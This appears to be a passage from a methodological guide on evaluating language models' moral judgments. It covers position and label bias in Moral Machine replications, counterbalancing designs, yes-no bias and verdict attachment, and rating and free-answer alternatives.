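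A middle course is to offer more fixed answers. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* did this with 307 dilemmas, adding a compromise between the two original options and a "reframed" option that changed the terms of the conflict. In a dilemma about exposing a colleague's mistake, for example, a compromise might give the colleague a day to report it first. People wrote the extra options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143.

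Human participants chose one of the extra options about 60% of the time when people had written them and 62% when GPT-5 had. For the 15 models, the figures were 41% and 82%. Models may prefer the way GPT-5 writes, but the two groups of options accompanied different dilemmas, so GPT-5's options may also have suited their dilemmas better. A study that adds options should have the same writer produce all of them.

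The instructions also affected the results. The main prompt told models to consider whether each option was ethical, whether it was feasible and whether it helped to resolve the conflict. The last criterion favors a compromise almost by definition. On average, the 12 models tested with several prompts chose the extra options 58% of the time with all three criteria, 49% with a neutral prompt and 60% with a prompt that stressed resolving the conflict. When the prompt mentioned only ethics, GPT-4o's share fell from 56% to 41%, while GPT-5's rose from 66% to 69%, so no single correction would make results from different prompts comparable.

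Extra options can also interfere with the factor under study. At Ruta's club dinner, an obvious third option is to read out the faults in the boats without revealing that Tomas overlooked them. This would persuade the members just as well in the side-effect version and spare Tomas the embarrassment, but it would achieve nothing in the means version, where only his embarrassment persuades them. A model offered this option might condemn reading out the full log more often in the side-effect version simply because Ruta had a kinder way to reach her goal.

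Leaving the option out doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may still take it into account. The researcher can check for this by collecting a few open-ended replies to each version. If so, adding to both versions that everyone in the club knows Tomas inspected the boats would rule the option out. Any reading of the faults would embarrass him, so Ruta would have no kinder way to use the list in either version.

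## Balancing the order and labels of the options

A study has to list its answer options in some order and give each a label, and both choices can affect the verdict. Position bias is a tendency to choose the option printed first or last, and label bias is a tendency to choose a particular label, such as "B" or "Case 1", in both cases regardless of what the option says. The standard remedy is counterbalancing, which means showing every item equally often in each order and with each labeling, so that neither bias favors a particular answer. A widely reused moral test of language models did not use counterbalancing.

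### The Moral Machine test

Visitors to the Moral Machine website decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail, and they have given about 40 million answers. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) turned the task into text. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 7B each judged 50,000 computer-generated dilemmas, and GPT-4 judged 10,000. In one dilemma, Case 1 has the car continue ahead and kill three elderly people who are crossing on a red signal. In Case 2, it swerves into a barrier and kills the man, woman and boy inside. Takemoto prompted the models to choose which case "is better for autonomous driving".

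The dilemmas varied nine features. Six were the two groups' size, species (human or pet), age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the car swerved, whether passengers or pedestrians would die, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Takemoto calculated an AMCE for each feature.

Most of the models preferred to spare humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. But unlike people, every model except Llama 2 mildly preferred to spare the less fit, and PaLM 2 slightly preferred to save fewer people. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to explain these choices, it often replied that fewer people would die, even when the groups were equal in size or it had saved the smaller one. Takemoto suggested that the model had overgeneralized from its training data.

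### How the layout created preferences

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the test with Llama 2 7B and got nearly identical results. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model either gave no usable answer or almost always chose "(B)". Yet the AMCEs were strongly significant, and most had reversed direction. They should have been about zero, because a model that always picks the second option isn't responding to the features.

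This led Oh and Demberg to check the program that generated the dilemmas. It had spread the features unevenly between the two cases. They wrote a corrected version and counted how often choosing Case 1 meant favoring each kind of character.

| Favored by choosing Case 1 | Original dilemmas | Rebalanced dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group / smaller group | 6,256 / 2,086 | 4,098 / 4,263 |
| Pets / humans | 6,278 / 2,039 | 4,115 / 4,176 |
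| Old / young | 6,385 / 2,071 | 4,176 / 4,186 |
| High status / low status | 6,237 / 2,070 | 4,110 / 4,158 |
| Fit / less fit | 6,109 / 2,094 | 4,156 / 4,350 |
| Males / females | 6,249 / 2,126 | 4,152 / 4,060 |

A model that always answers "Case 1" favors pets in 6,278 of 8,317 comparisons (75%) in the original dilemmas. Its AMCE for species is therefore about −0.51, which looks like a strong preference for pets even though its answers don't depend on the content of the dilemmas. In the rebalanced set, the same model favors pets in 4,115 of 8,291 comparisons (49.6%), so the apparent preference disappears.

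Two other features were not balanced at all in the original dilemmas. One case always spared the pedestrians and the other always spared the passengers, and the car always swerved in the same case. (The counts and the printed example are inconsistent about which group Case 1 spared.) No analysis of those answers can separate a preference for sparing passengers from a preference for a case label.

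How much damage an uneven layout does depends on how strongly the model leans. If a model ignores the content and says "Case 1" at rate p, and a share q of the comparisons put a feature in Case 1, the false effect is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Under the original prompt, Llama 2 chose Case 1 in only 53% of its usable answers. A steady lean of that size creates a false effect of 0.06 × 0.51, or about 3 percentage points, on each feature in the table. If Llama 2's published effects were larger than that, something else must explain them, such as a lean that varied by kind of dilemma. GPT-4 leaned further, choosing Case 1 33% of the time and Case 2 59% on the rebalanced dilemmas. On the original layout, a lean of that size would by itself create effects of about 15 points.

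PaLM 2's odd results may have the same source. In the original dilemmas, Case 2 was usually the one that spared humans, females, the less fit, people of low status and the smaller group, and PaLM 2's choices leaned toward all five. A bias toward Case 2, followed by a stock justification, would also explain why its answers included false claims of having saved lives. This is a conjecture, because Oh and Demberg did not test PaLM 2, but Takemoto's public archive, *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), includes the responses, so anyone could count how often it chose Case 2. According to the archive's notes, the original website randomized which outcome appeared on the left and recorded it in a column called "LeftHand".

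After rebalancing, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still favored some features consistently, though often not the ones Takemoto had reported. But one version of OLMo, an open model, chose "Case 2" in 99% of the 50,000 dilemmas, and most features had close to zero effect on its choices.

GPT-3.5 tended to save the larger group in Takemoto's test but the smaller one in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024). Takemoto's layout is unlikely to explain much of this difference, because GPT-3.5 hardly favored either case in the rebalanced dilemmas (46% against 49%). The 2024 paper suggests that the cause may be the phrase "better for autonomous driving", which was in Takemoto's prompt and not in its own, but it did not test this.

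### Telling position from label

Oh and Demberg also measured how often a model changed which group it spared when only the format changed. In one variant, they swapped the labels, putting "Case 2" first, but left the descriptions in place. In another, they swapped the descriptions and left "Case 1" first. The table compares the flip rates, in percent, with those of three imaginary models that each respond to only one thing.

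| Model | "Case 1/2" becomes "(A)/(B)" | Labels swapped | Descriptions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to content | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds only to position | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Responds only to the label | depends on the new labels | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53 | 65 | 52 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 10 | 78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 39 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20 | 37 | 19 |

Mistral seems to respond mostly to position, although Oh and Demberg describe it as preferring a label. They ran three of the four possible arrangements, leaving out the one that moves each description together with its label. That arrangement would have settled the question, because a pure position bias would flip every answer and a pure label bias would flip none.

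Some of these flips are ordinary sampling variation, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.6. The study reports no repeats of the identical prompt, which would have measured this variation directly. However, putting two vertical bars between the instructions and the cases changed 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, so repeating the same prompt would probably change no more than 11% of them.

Oh and Demberg conclude that these models can't reason about moral dilemmas. Their main evidence is a control in which people die in one case and are spared in the other. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly in 99% of these items with "Case" labels and 94% with letters, so it could follow the format. They argue that it failed on the dilemmas because it couldn't weigh the values in them.

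The control is equally consistent with another explanation, that the model has stable values and a moderate position bias. The bias would then determine its answers only in close cases. Many Moral Machine dilemmas should be close. For example, a model without gender prejudice has no reason to prefer a group of men to an otherwise identical group of women, so something else must determine its choice.

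Results from dilemmas that differed in one feature support the same conclusion. Oh and Demberg counted a flip unless the model gave the same answer to three differently formatted prompts. Llama 3 8B flipped on 67% of the gender dilemmas and 45% of those about group size. Random guessing would produce flips on 75% of dilemmas, not the roughly 50% that Oh and Demberg took as a sign that the model couldn't tell the options apart. The difference between gender and group size is more informative, because it suggests that the number of lives mattered more to the model than gender did.

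### Order effects in newer models

Researchers knew about order and label biases before anyone studied them in Moral Machine evaluations. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options changed models' accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks by 13 to 75 points, and Zheng and colleagues attributed more of the bias to labels than to position. Sclar and colleagues showed that separators, capitals and spacing could also change scores.

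The models that Oh and Demberg tested are now old, and later ones vary widely. In *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024), 20 models chose between two actions in 1,730 dilemmas, such as whether to reveal a brother's affair. When the order of the actions changed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same choice 96% of the time, and Llama 3 70B did so 92% of the time. Agreement fell to 83% and 78%, respectively, when the comparison also included prompts that asked whether the first action was better than the second.

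Yuan and colleagues then measured preferences only on dilemmas where a model gave the same answer to all four prompts. They report that models preferred truth to loyalty in 93% of these. Excluding the other dilemmas removes answers that depend on order, but it also removes close cases, so the models' preferences look more one-sided than they are.

In 2026, Wasson and colleagues found more instability when they derived a ranking of seven moral principles from each set of 21 comparisons. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 sets. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest, with three of its six sets unchanged. This measure is demanding because a single near-tie that crosses 50% can alter a ranking. The label "Situation 1" always came first, so the design can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the label.

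Recent models can also differ sharply in how much option order affects them, so a researcher can't assume that a recent model is unaffected. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked four recent models which of two attributes a future update should improve. When the order of the options was reversed, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed their choice in nearly half of the decisive pairs, while GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4 31B rarely did. These weren't moral dilemmas, and many of the pairs may have been close calls.

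A model's overall rate of choosing the first option is a poor test for order effects, because opposite effects on different items can cancel out. In *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, which doesn't rule out order effects on individual items. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) gave pairs of statements to Jev, a model built to choose between given options, in two political science replications. Swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in the first study and 8.5% in the second, although the model leaned toward the second option in the first study and had almost no overall lean in the second. Repeating identical requests changed only 1.4% of the winners, so most of the flips were due to order.

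### What balancing does to the effect

Balancing stops position bias from creating a preference where none exists, but it doesn't remove the bias from the answers. To see what remains, let b be a model's pull toward an action because of its content, and d its pull toward whichever option comes first. Both are in log-odds, where 0 corresponds to a probability of 50% and 1 to 73%. The logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts log-odds into a probability. If the two pulls add up, the model chooses the action with probability s(b + d) when it comes first and s(b − d) when it comes second. The balanced rate is the mean of the two:

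½[s(b + d) + s(b − d)].

For a content pull of b = 1, the results are:

| Position pull d | Action first | Action second | Balanced rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% |

The balanced rate always stays on the correct side of 50%. Since s(b − d) = 1 − s(d − b), we can rewrite it as

½ + ½[s(d + b) − s(d − b)].

The function s always rises, so the bracket has the same sign as b and is zero when b is zero. But s flattens out at high values, so the bracket shrinks as d grows. At d = 3, a preference of 23 points above an even split shrinks to 5 points above it. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* also notes that position cancels out of its scores, but that models sensitive to position have scores closer to 50% and wider intervals.

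The OLMo version that nearly always said "Case 2" is an extreme example. In the rebalanced dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians, it chose "Case 1" 237 times, always sparing the passengers. Case 1 spared the passengers in about 12,540 dilemmas and the pedestrians in about 12,550, so the model chose it in about 2% of the first group and none of the second. Its balanced rate of sparing passengers was only about 51%. But if the pulls of position and content add in log-odds, these counts imply a content pull of at least 2.2. With no position effect, a pull of 2.2 would mean sparing passengers 90% of the time.

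A researcher can undo the shrinkage by converting the rate for each order into log-odds before averaging. In the last row of the table, 98% and 12% become about 4 and −2. Their mean is 1, the content pull, and half their difference is 3, the position pull. A strong position pull makes the estimate less precise. With 100 calls per order, the standard error of b is about 0.41 in that row, compared with 0.16 when there is no position pull. If the model picks the first option on every call, the log-odds are infinite and the method fails, so it is better to change the format than to correct the numbers.

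Position bias can also distort a factor effect even after balancing. Suppose a model has the same content pull toward "permissible", b = 1, in both versions of a story, but one version is longer and harder to follow, so the model relies more on option position there. If d = 0 in the clear version and d = 3 in the confusing one, the balanced approval rates are 73% and 55%. The researcher would report a factor effect of −18 points that comes from the difference in clarity, not from moral content. Comparing the two versions' flip rates would reveal the problem.

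Shrinkage also affects comparisons between models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations and measured the distance between each one's nine AMCEs and those of people. The distance fell by about 21% for every tenfold increase in model size, which Takemoto takes as evidence that moral judgment improves with scale. But if a small model and a large one both weighed the nine features exactly as people do, and only the small one had a strong position bias, the small model's AMCEs would shrink toward zero and it would look less human for that reason alone. An uneven layout would also add false effects. The paper refers readers to the 2023 study for how it generated its dilemmas and includes no balance table. Takemoto cites Oh and Demberg only to support the remark that other prompts might change the numbers, and expects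 the trend to hold. Separating the content pull from the position pull for each model would test that expectation.

The "Case 1" and "Case 2" prompt is still in use, for example in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), so readers of Moral Machine results should check whether the dilemmas were balanced.

### Setting up a balanced test

A sound design crosses order with label. Suppose the question is whether Ruta may read out the inspection log at her rowing club's dinner. The two answers then need four arrangements:

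| First line | Second line |
|---|---|
| K. Permissible | T. Impermissible |
| K. Impermissible | T. Permissible |
| T. Permissible | K. Impermissible |
| T. Impermissible | K. Permissible |

Letters with no obvious order are better labels than "A" and "B", which would appear as "B" before "A" in half of the arrangements. Oh and Demberg found that this unusual order lowered even Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on items with a clear answer. Each version of the story should appear equally often in all four arrangements of order and labels, which makes eight cells for a minimal pair.

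Assigning an arrangement to each story at random is less reliable in a small study. With 40 stories, about 15% of random assignments put one of the two answers first in at least 25 stories. With a 25 to 15 split, a model that always picked the first option would appear to prefer that answer by 25 percentage points. Showing every story in every arrangement removes this risk and also shows which stories get a different answer when the arrangement changes.

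Before calling any model, the researcher should count how often each level of each factor, and any incidental wording that belongs to one option, appears in each position and under each label. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) noticed that models reacted to the word "swerving" itself. They removed it, listed the two groups as plain bullet points, and ran every dilemma in both orders.

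A quick way to check the whole analysis before paying for any model answers is to run it on invented answers from four respondents: one that always picks the first option, one that always picks the second, one that always picks "K" and one that always picks "T". Every factor effect should be zero for each respondent. On Takemoto's original layout, the respondent that always picks the first option would have shown a 51-point preference for pets.

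The next step is to test a content-free item, in which both options say the same thing. If a model picks the first option 80% of the time with the labels balanced, its position pull on that item is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. This value is useful as a warning but shouldn't be used to correct results on the real stories, because the pull can change with the question, as it did for Jev. The pilot should also include an item with an obvious answer, to check that the model can use the format.

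If the bias is strong, the researcher can drop the labels and have the model write out its chosen action. Jin and colleagues did this by having the model complete a sentence about whom the car should save. Instructions are less likely to help. *GYROval* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that neither telling a model that the order is random nor asking it to reason step by step eliminates the bias. It concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy for commercial models that return only text. A few models are designed to avoid the problem. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), Von, a decision model built to ignore option order, never changed its answer on a test of social bias when the options were reordered, while gpt-oss-20B did so on 2.5% to 6.4% of items, depending on the category.

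With more than two options, running every order soon becomes impractical, because ten options can appear in more than 3.6 million orders. A Latin square needs only ten of these, chosen so that each option appears once in each position. *CCD-Bench* (2025) used one for 2,182 cultural dilemmas with ten answers each and found only negligible differences between positions across 17 models. These small differences mean that the models, taken together, had little position bias. *CCD-Bench* attributes them to the Latin square, but that design only spreads a position bias evenly over the options.

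The results should include the factor effect for each arrangement as well as the average, and the flip rate beside the noise floor. Even a fully balanced test leaves one format bias, verdict attachment, which is a tendency to give the affirmative verdict ("permissible") regardless of its position or label.

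## Separating approval from the word "yes"

Balancing the order and labels of the answers doesn't help if the question's wording favors one verdict. A model that tends to say "no" will look strict when asked whether it is permissible for Ruta to read out the inspection log, and lenient when asked whether it is impermissible. This is yes-no bias, a shift in the verdict when the question is reversed so that "yes" and "no" swap meanings.

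### Asking the question both ways

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) measured yes-no bias in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The first study compared the models with 285 people from a representative US sample. It used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). A second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. A third used everyday conflicts adapted from r/AmITheAsshole.

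404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the reversal with a scenario in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question is whether you leave the meeting to help, and the other is whether you stay in the meeting rather than help. Answering "no" to both is inconsistent, but the models tended to do so. On the Reddit stories, reversing the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points, depending on the model.

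The models also showed omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, and in the moral dilemmas they showed it more strongly than people did. The difference was largest in questions about helping others. People chose to help about half the time, whether helping required action or meant carrying on as before. The models also chose to help about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before.

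A single question can't separate omission bias, a preference for inaction, from a bias toward the word "no". Suppose a vignette says that you hate your job but that it helps many people. If a model answers "no" to "Do you quit?", either bias could explain the answer. Also asking "Do you stay?" separates the two, because omission bias then produces "yes".

In their last study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of both biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chatbot made from it, and Centaur, which was trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases. The comparison with Centaur is more informative, because a pretrained model could appear unbiased simply by answering almost at random. Centaur's results show that further training alone doesn't create the biases, so chatbot training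 is the likelier cause. But this evidence comes from one model family and doesn't show which part of chatbot training is responsible.

### What a reversed question leaves unexplained

Suppose a researcher asks, "Do you approve of reading out the log? Answer only with yes or no." A model that approves will affirm what the question proposes, use the word "yes" and pick the option printed first. If the question is "Do you oppose reading out the log?", a model with the same opinion has to reject what the question proposes, use the word "no" and pick the option printed second. If the model's opinion seems to differ between the two questions, any of these three changes could be the cause, and each needs a different remedy.

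In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang of Princeton University varied the three separately. The study used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them copied word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. Each dilemma presents a choice between following a moral rule and serving the greater good by breaking the rule or causing harm. The two main questions differ in a single word, "approve" or "oppose".

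Let p(+) be the rate at which a model endorses the greater-good course when "yes" stands for it, and p(−) the rate when "no" stands for it. Then

stance: z = p(+) + p(−) − 1

bias: b = p(+) − p(−).

Both z and b run from −1 to +1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" 30% of the time and "yes" to "Do you oppose?" 20% of the time. It says "no" to "Do you oppose?" the other 80% of the time, which also endorses the course of action. So p(+) = 0.30 and p(−) = 0.80, which gives z = 0.10 and b = −0.50. The model slightly favors the course of action and strongly avoids "yes". Asking only the first question would give 30% support, while asking only the second would give 80%.

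A quick way to spot the problem is to add the "yes" rates for the two questions. They should total 100% if the model is consistent, but here they total 50%, so the bias is 50 points.

The next step is to print "no or yes" in half of the prompts. Suppose b is −0.50 when "yes" comes first and −0.30 when "no" does. Half the sum, −0.40, is the part of b that doesn't depend on the order. Half the difference, −0.10, is the position bias. In this example it favors the option printed last, so it lowers b by 0.10 when "yes" comes first and raises it by the same amount when "no" does.

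The part that stays, which Huang calls the "word term", still combines two things, because "yes" is always both a word and an affirmative verdict. To separate them, Huang had the models answer with letters. The prompt assigns "A" to yes and "B" to no, or the reverse, and varies which comes first. With the two questions, this makes eight forms. Affirming means approving of the course in four forms and opposing it in the other four. A model should therefore affirm in half of its answers, whatever it thinks of the course. Any excess is verdict attachment, which Huang measures as the share of affirmative answers minus the share of negative ones.

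### Two models with opposite problems

Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, making 1.35 million calls across 23 configurations, with each reasoning setting counted separately. The main analysis leaves out the two veterinary dilemmas that some models refused to judge. The table shows eight of the 23 configurations. The yes-no contrast is b in the usual order, and it equals the sum of the word and position terms, apart from rounding.

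| Model and reasoning setting | Yes-no contrast | Word | Position | Verdict attachment (letters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, none | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5, none | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, none | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
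| GPT-5.4 mini, none | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

Sonnet 4.5's "yes" rates for the two questions added up to only 9%, but when it answered with letters, it affirmed about as often as it rejected. The model was biased against the word "yes" and the first option on the page, but had no general tendency to reject. The exact sizes of these biases are uncertain because only 43% of its planned sets of yes-no answers were complete and readable, and its letter results cover 11 of the 18 dilemmas.

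Luna has the opposite profile. Reversing the question and balancing the order would reveal almost no bias. But when Luna answered with letters, the averages imply that it affirmed 57% of the "approve" questions and 85% of the "oppose" questions. Those rates add up to 142%, so it often affirmed both questions about the same course of action. Huang repeated the test with five pairs of labels and three reasoning settings. Luna's attachment ranged from 0.16 to 0.42, and all 15 confidence intervals excluded zero.

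Huang concludes that a balanced yes-no test passes the models whose largest bias it can't detect. That is correct, but the practical harm depends on the answer format. Luna's net bias was close to zero on ordinary yes-no questions, so a study that used them would get nearly undistorted answers on average. The harm is greater when a researcher replaces "yes" and "no" with letters to avoid yes-no bias and then asks the question in only one direction.

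Luna may have a bias against the word "yes" that is about as strong as its bias toward affirming, so that the two cancel in a yes-no question. Or the attachment may arise only when the prompt assigns labels to "yes" and "no". The second explanation seems more likely, because Luna leaned toward "I do" by 0.29 when the labels were "I do" and "I do not", which doesn't suggest a bias against yes-like words. The letter prompts also define one letter as "yes", so part of the attachment could be a pull toward whichever label appears next to that word.

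The choice of labels mattered for other models too. Sonnet 5's attachment was +0.26 with letters and +0.25 with numerals, but −0.10 with plus and minus signs. A test with one pair of labels is therefore weak evidence about a study that uses a different pair.

Every configuration had at least one component whose confidence interval excluded zero. After Huang corrected for the number of comparisons and ignored effects of 0.05 or less, 20 of the 23 still did. Newer models weren't consistently better, and they didn't all lean the same way. The older models in Cheung and colleagues' study leaned toward "no", while Sonnet 5 leans slightly toward "yes", so no standard correction could work for both.

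The yes-no format also changes answers outside moral dilemmas. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models share people's well-documented tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. For example, "Is the weather good?" can produce a different answer from "Is the weather good or bad?" Braun found that changing questions into a yes-no format significantly affected models' answers across several tasks and in English, German and Polish. But a bias toward one of the two words is different from a tendency to agree. Sonnet 4.5 rarely said "yes", but when it answered with letters instead, it showed no bias toward affirming or rejecting.

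### Why close calls show the most bias

A model that is certain about a dilemma will give the same verdict however the researcher asks. Yes-no bias therefore appears mainly where the model is nearly undecided. Huang describes this with a curve. Let θ be the model's stance on a dilemma, measured on a rating scale from −1 to +1 without any yes-no question. Let m be the shift that the question's direction causes, and let w be the range of stances over which the model wavers. With s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) as before,

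p(+) = s((θ + m)/w) and p(−) = s((θ − m)/w).

A small w means the model switches abruptly from one course to the other. The table uses invented values, m = −0.2 and w = 0.2.

| Stance θ | Endorses when "yes" stands for the course | Endorses when "no" stands for it | Bias b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 73% | −0.46 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 95% | −0.22 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 99% | −0.04 | 97% |

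This bias can distort the measured effect of a factor. Suppose a model's stance is 0.4 when a harm is a side effect and 0 when it is a means. A researcher who asks only "Do you approve?" will find that making the harm a means lowers endorsement by 46 percentage points. One who asks only "Do you oppose?" will find a drop of 22 points. Averaging the two results gives 34 points. The bias doesn't cancel out when the two versions are compared, because it doesn't add the same number of points to both. The same underlying shift changes more answers in the version where the model is less decided.

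It also means that a low average bias can have different causes. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was nearly undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so its small contrast is good evidence that yes-no questions hardly affect it, although its answers with letters were biased. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly undecided on only three dilemmas, so a bias had little chance to appear. Opus 5 at maximum reasoning switched so abruptly (w = 0.03) that its fitted curve is weak evidence of how large a shift it might have.

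Huang tested the curve by using Haiku 4.5's results to predict its bias on ten other dilemmas, five of them written for the study. The average predictions were close: −0.44 for the word term, against an observed −0.49, and −0.37 for position, against −0.32. The predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of .20 and .39. For position, assuming the same average as before would have been more accurate. The curve is useful for describing where bias appears, but it isn't reliable enough to correct the verdict on a particular story.

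### What extra reasoning changed

Requesting more reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will do any. On its low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of calls. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, it used a median of seven.

Where models did reason at length, the largest yes-no contrasts shrank. Sonnet 4.5's went from −0.91 to −0.22, Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.42, and Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04. At Sonnet 4.6's maximum setting, the position term shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but the word term stayed at about −0.15. A little reasoning made GPT-5.4 mini worse, raising its contrast from 0.01 to 0.19 and its verdict attachment from 0.22 to 0.32. Luna's attachment improved from 0.42 to 0.22, but this didn't show in its contrast, which stayed near −0.08 at every setting.

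The Sonnet 4.6 result depends partly on how Huang's program read the answers. At the maximum setting, the program failed to read 2,400 of the 6,912 yes-no replies. In all but one of these, the model gave a clear answer but put it inside emphasis marks with a period. These replies were more common on close dilemmas (47%) than on clearer ones (25%), so discarding them removed many of the cases where bias is largest. Counting them as answers changed the word term from −0.16 to −0.11.

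Reasoning may also reduce the average bias by making the model more decided, without making it less biased on the dilemmas that remain close. For Haiku, the fitted shift m fell by 59% with reasoning, but w fell by a similar proportion. At an exact tie, the curve predicts a word bias of about −0.50 without reasoning and −0.54 with it. The second figure is less certain because many answers were nearly unanimous. Still, a researcher who chooses hard dilemmas shouldn't expect reasoning to remove the bias.

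### Replacing yes and no with ratings

One remedy is to ask for a numerical rating of how acceptable an action is. Huang asked for separate ratings of the greater-good action and its alternative, each in a new conversation. The prompts varied the length of the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), which end meant "acceptable", and whether the question asked what was acceptable, what was right or what one should do. This gives 24 forms across the two actions. The stance θ is the average rating of the greater-good action minus that of the alternative, after converting both to a scale from 0 to 1.

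The ratings were much steadier than the yes-no answers. The typical spread of θ across equivalent forms was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, whereas the largest yes-no contrast exceeded 0.9. Most of the spread came from question wording and scale direction, while scale length accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation between forms.

Repeating a prompt was less useful than varying it. Repeated ratings were all identical in 40% of cases, and differences between repeats accounted for only about 10% of the total variation in a typical configuration. Six ratings of a story will therefore reveal more if each uses a different form of the prompt.

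However, stance measures how the model rates the plan relative to staying silent, which is slightly different from whether it finds the plan permissible. If a model rates Ruta's plan 8 out of 10 and staying silent 9 out of 10, its stance is −0.10, although it finds the plan quite acceptable. A researcher interested in permissibility should compare the plan's own ratings in the means and side-effect versions, and would have to decide where on the scale "permissible" begins before turning those ratings into verdicts.

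### Letting the model answer freely

Huang's other remedy removes the answer options. The model receives the dilemma and writes in its own words what it would do. A second model, the judge, then labels the answer as committing to the greater-good course, the rule-following course or neither, without having to decide which course is right.

This worked well in 21 configurations. Two judges, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and in all 159 disagreements one judge found a clear commitment and the other didn't. Changing the order of the judge's options in 2,257 pairs of judgments didn't reverse any verdicts.

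Huang also checked 120 answers, chosen to include many hard cases, without seeing the judges' labels. He almost always agreed with the judges about which course an answer favored. He agreed with one judge 88% of the time, and with the other 78%, about whether the answer made a commitment. Studies with many hedged answers should therefore have at least one person, and preferably more, read a sample.

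Agreement between judges shows that they can read the answers reliably, but not that the answers are free from bias. To check for bias, Huang compared the free answers with the ratings across dilemmas and found a median correlation of .87. The correlation with the stance z from the balanced yes-no questions was also .87. Three quite different methods therefore put the dilemmas in a similar order.

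But a correlation can't detect a shift that affects every dilemma equally. If free answers favored the rule by an extra 0.2 on every story, the correlation would stay the same. Such a shift is plausible because the free-answer prompt asks what the model would do, while the yes-no questions ask what it approves of. The free-answer prompt also tells the model that it must decide, so the 97.5% commitment rate doesn't show how often it would have chosen a side without that instruction.

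### Whether "approve" and "oppose" are opposites

The measure of bias, b, assumes that a model opposes anything it doesn't approve of. But someone who neither approves nor disapproves of Ruta's plan could honestly answer "no" to both questions, and b would count this neutrality as bias.

Huang gives three reasons to doubt that neutrality explains the results. First, the models nearly always chose a course of action in their free answers, although this evidence is weaker because they were told to decide. Second, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were both close to undecided on almost every dilemma, yet only Sonnet 4.5 avoided "yes". The third reason is the strongest. When the answers were letters, a neutral model should have chosen whichever letter meant "no" for both questions, but Sonnet 4.5 affirmed and rejected about equally often.

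The choice of questions still affects the size of the bias. Huang repeated the tests on three configurations without reasoning, but replaced the "approve" and "oppose" questions with pairs in the style of Cheung and colleagues, in which each question asks about one of the two courses of action.

| Model and measure | "Approve" and "oppose" | Question about each course |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, yes-no contrast | −0.74 | −0.94 |
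| Sonnet 4.5, yes-no contrast | −0.91 | −0.96 |
| Luna, word term | −0.03 | −0.29 |
| Luna, verdict attachment with letters | +0.42 | +0.13 |

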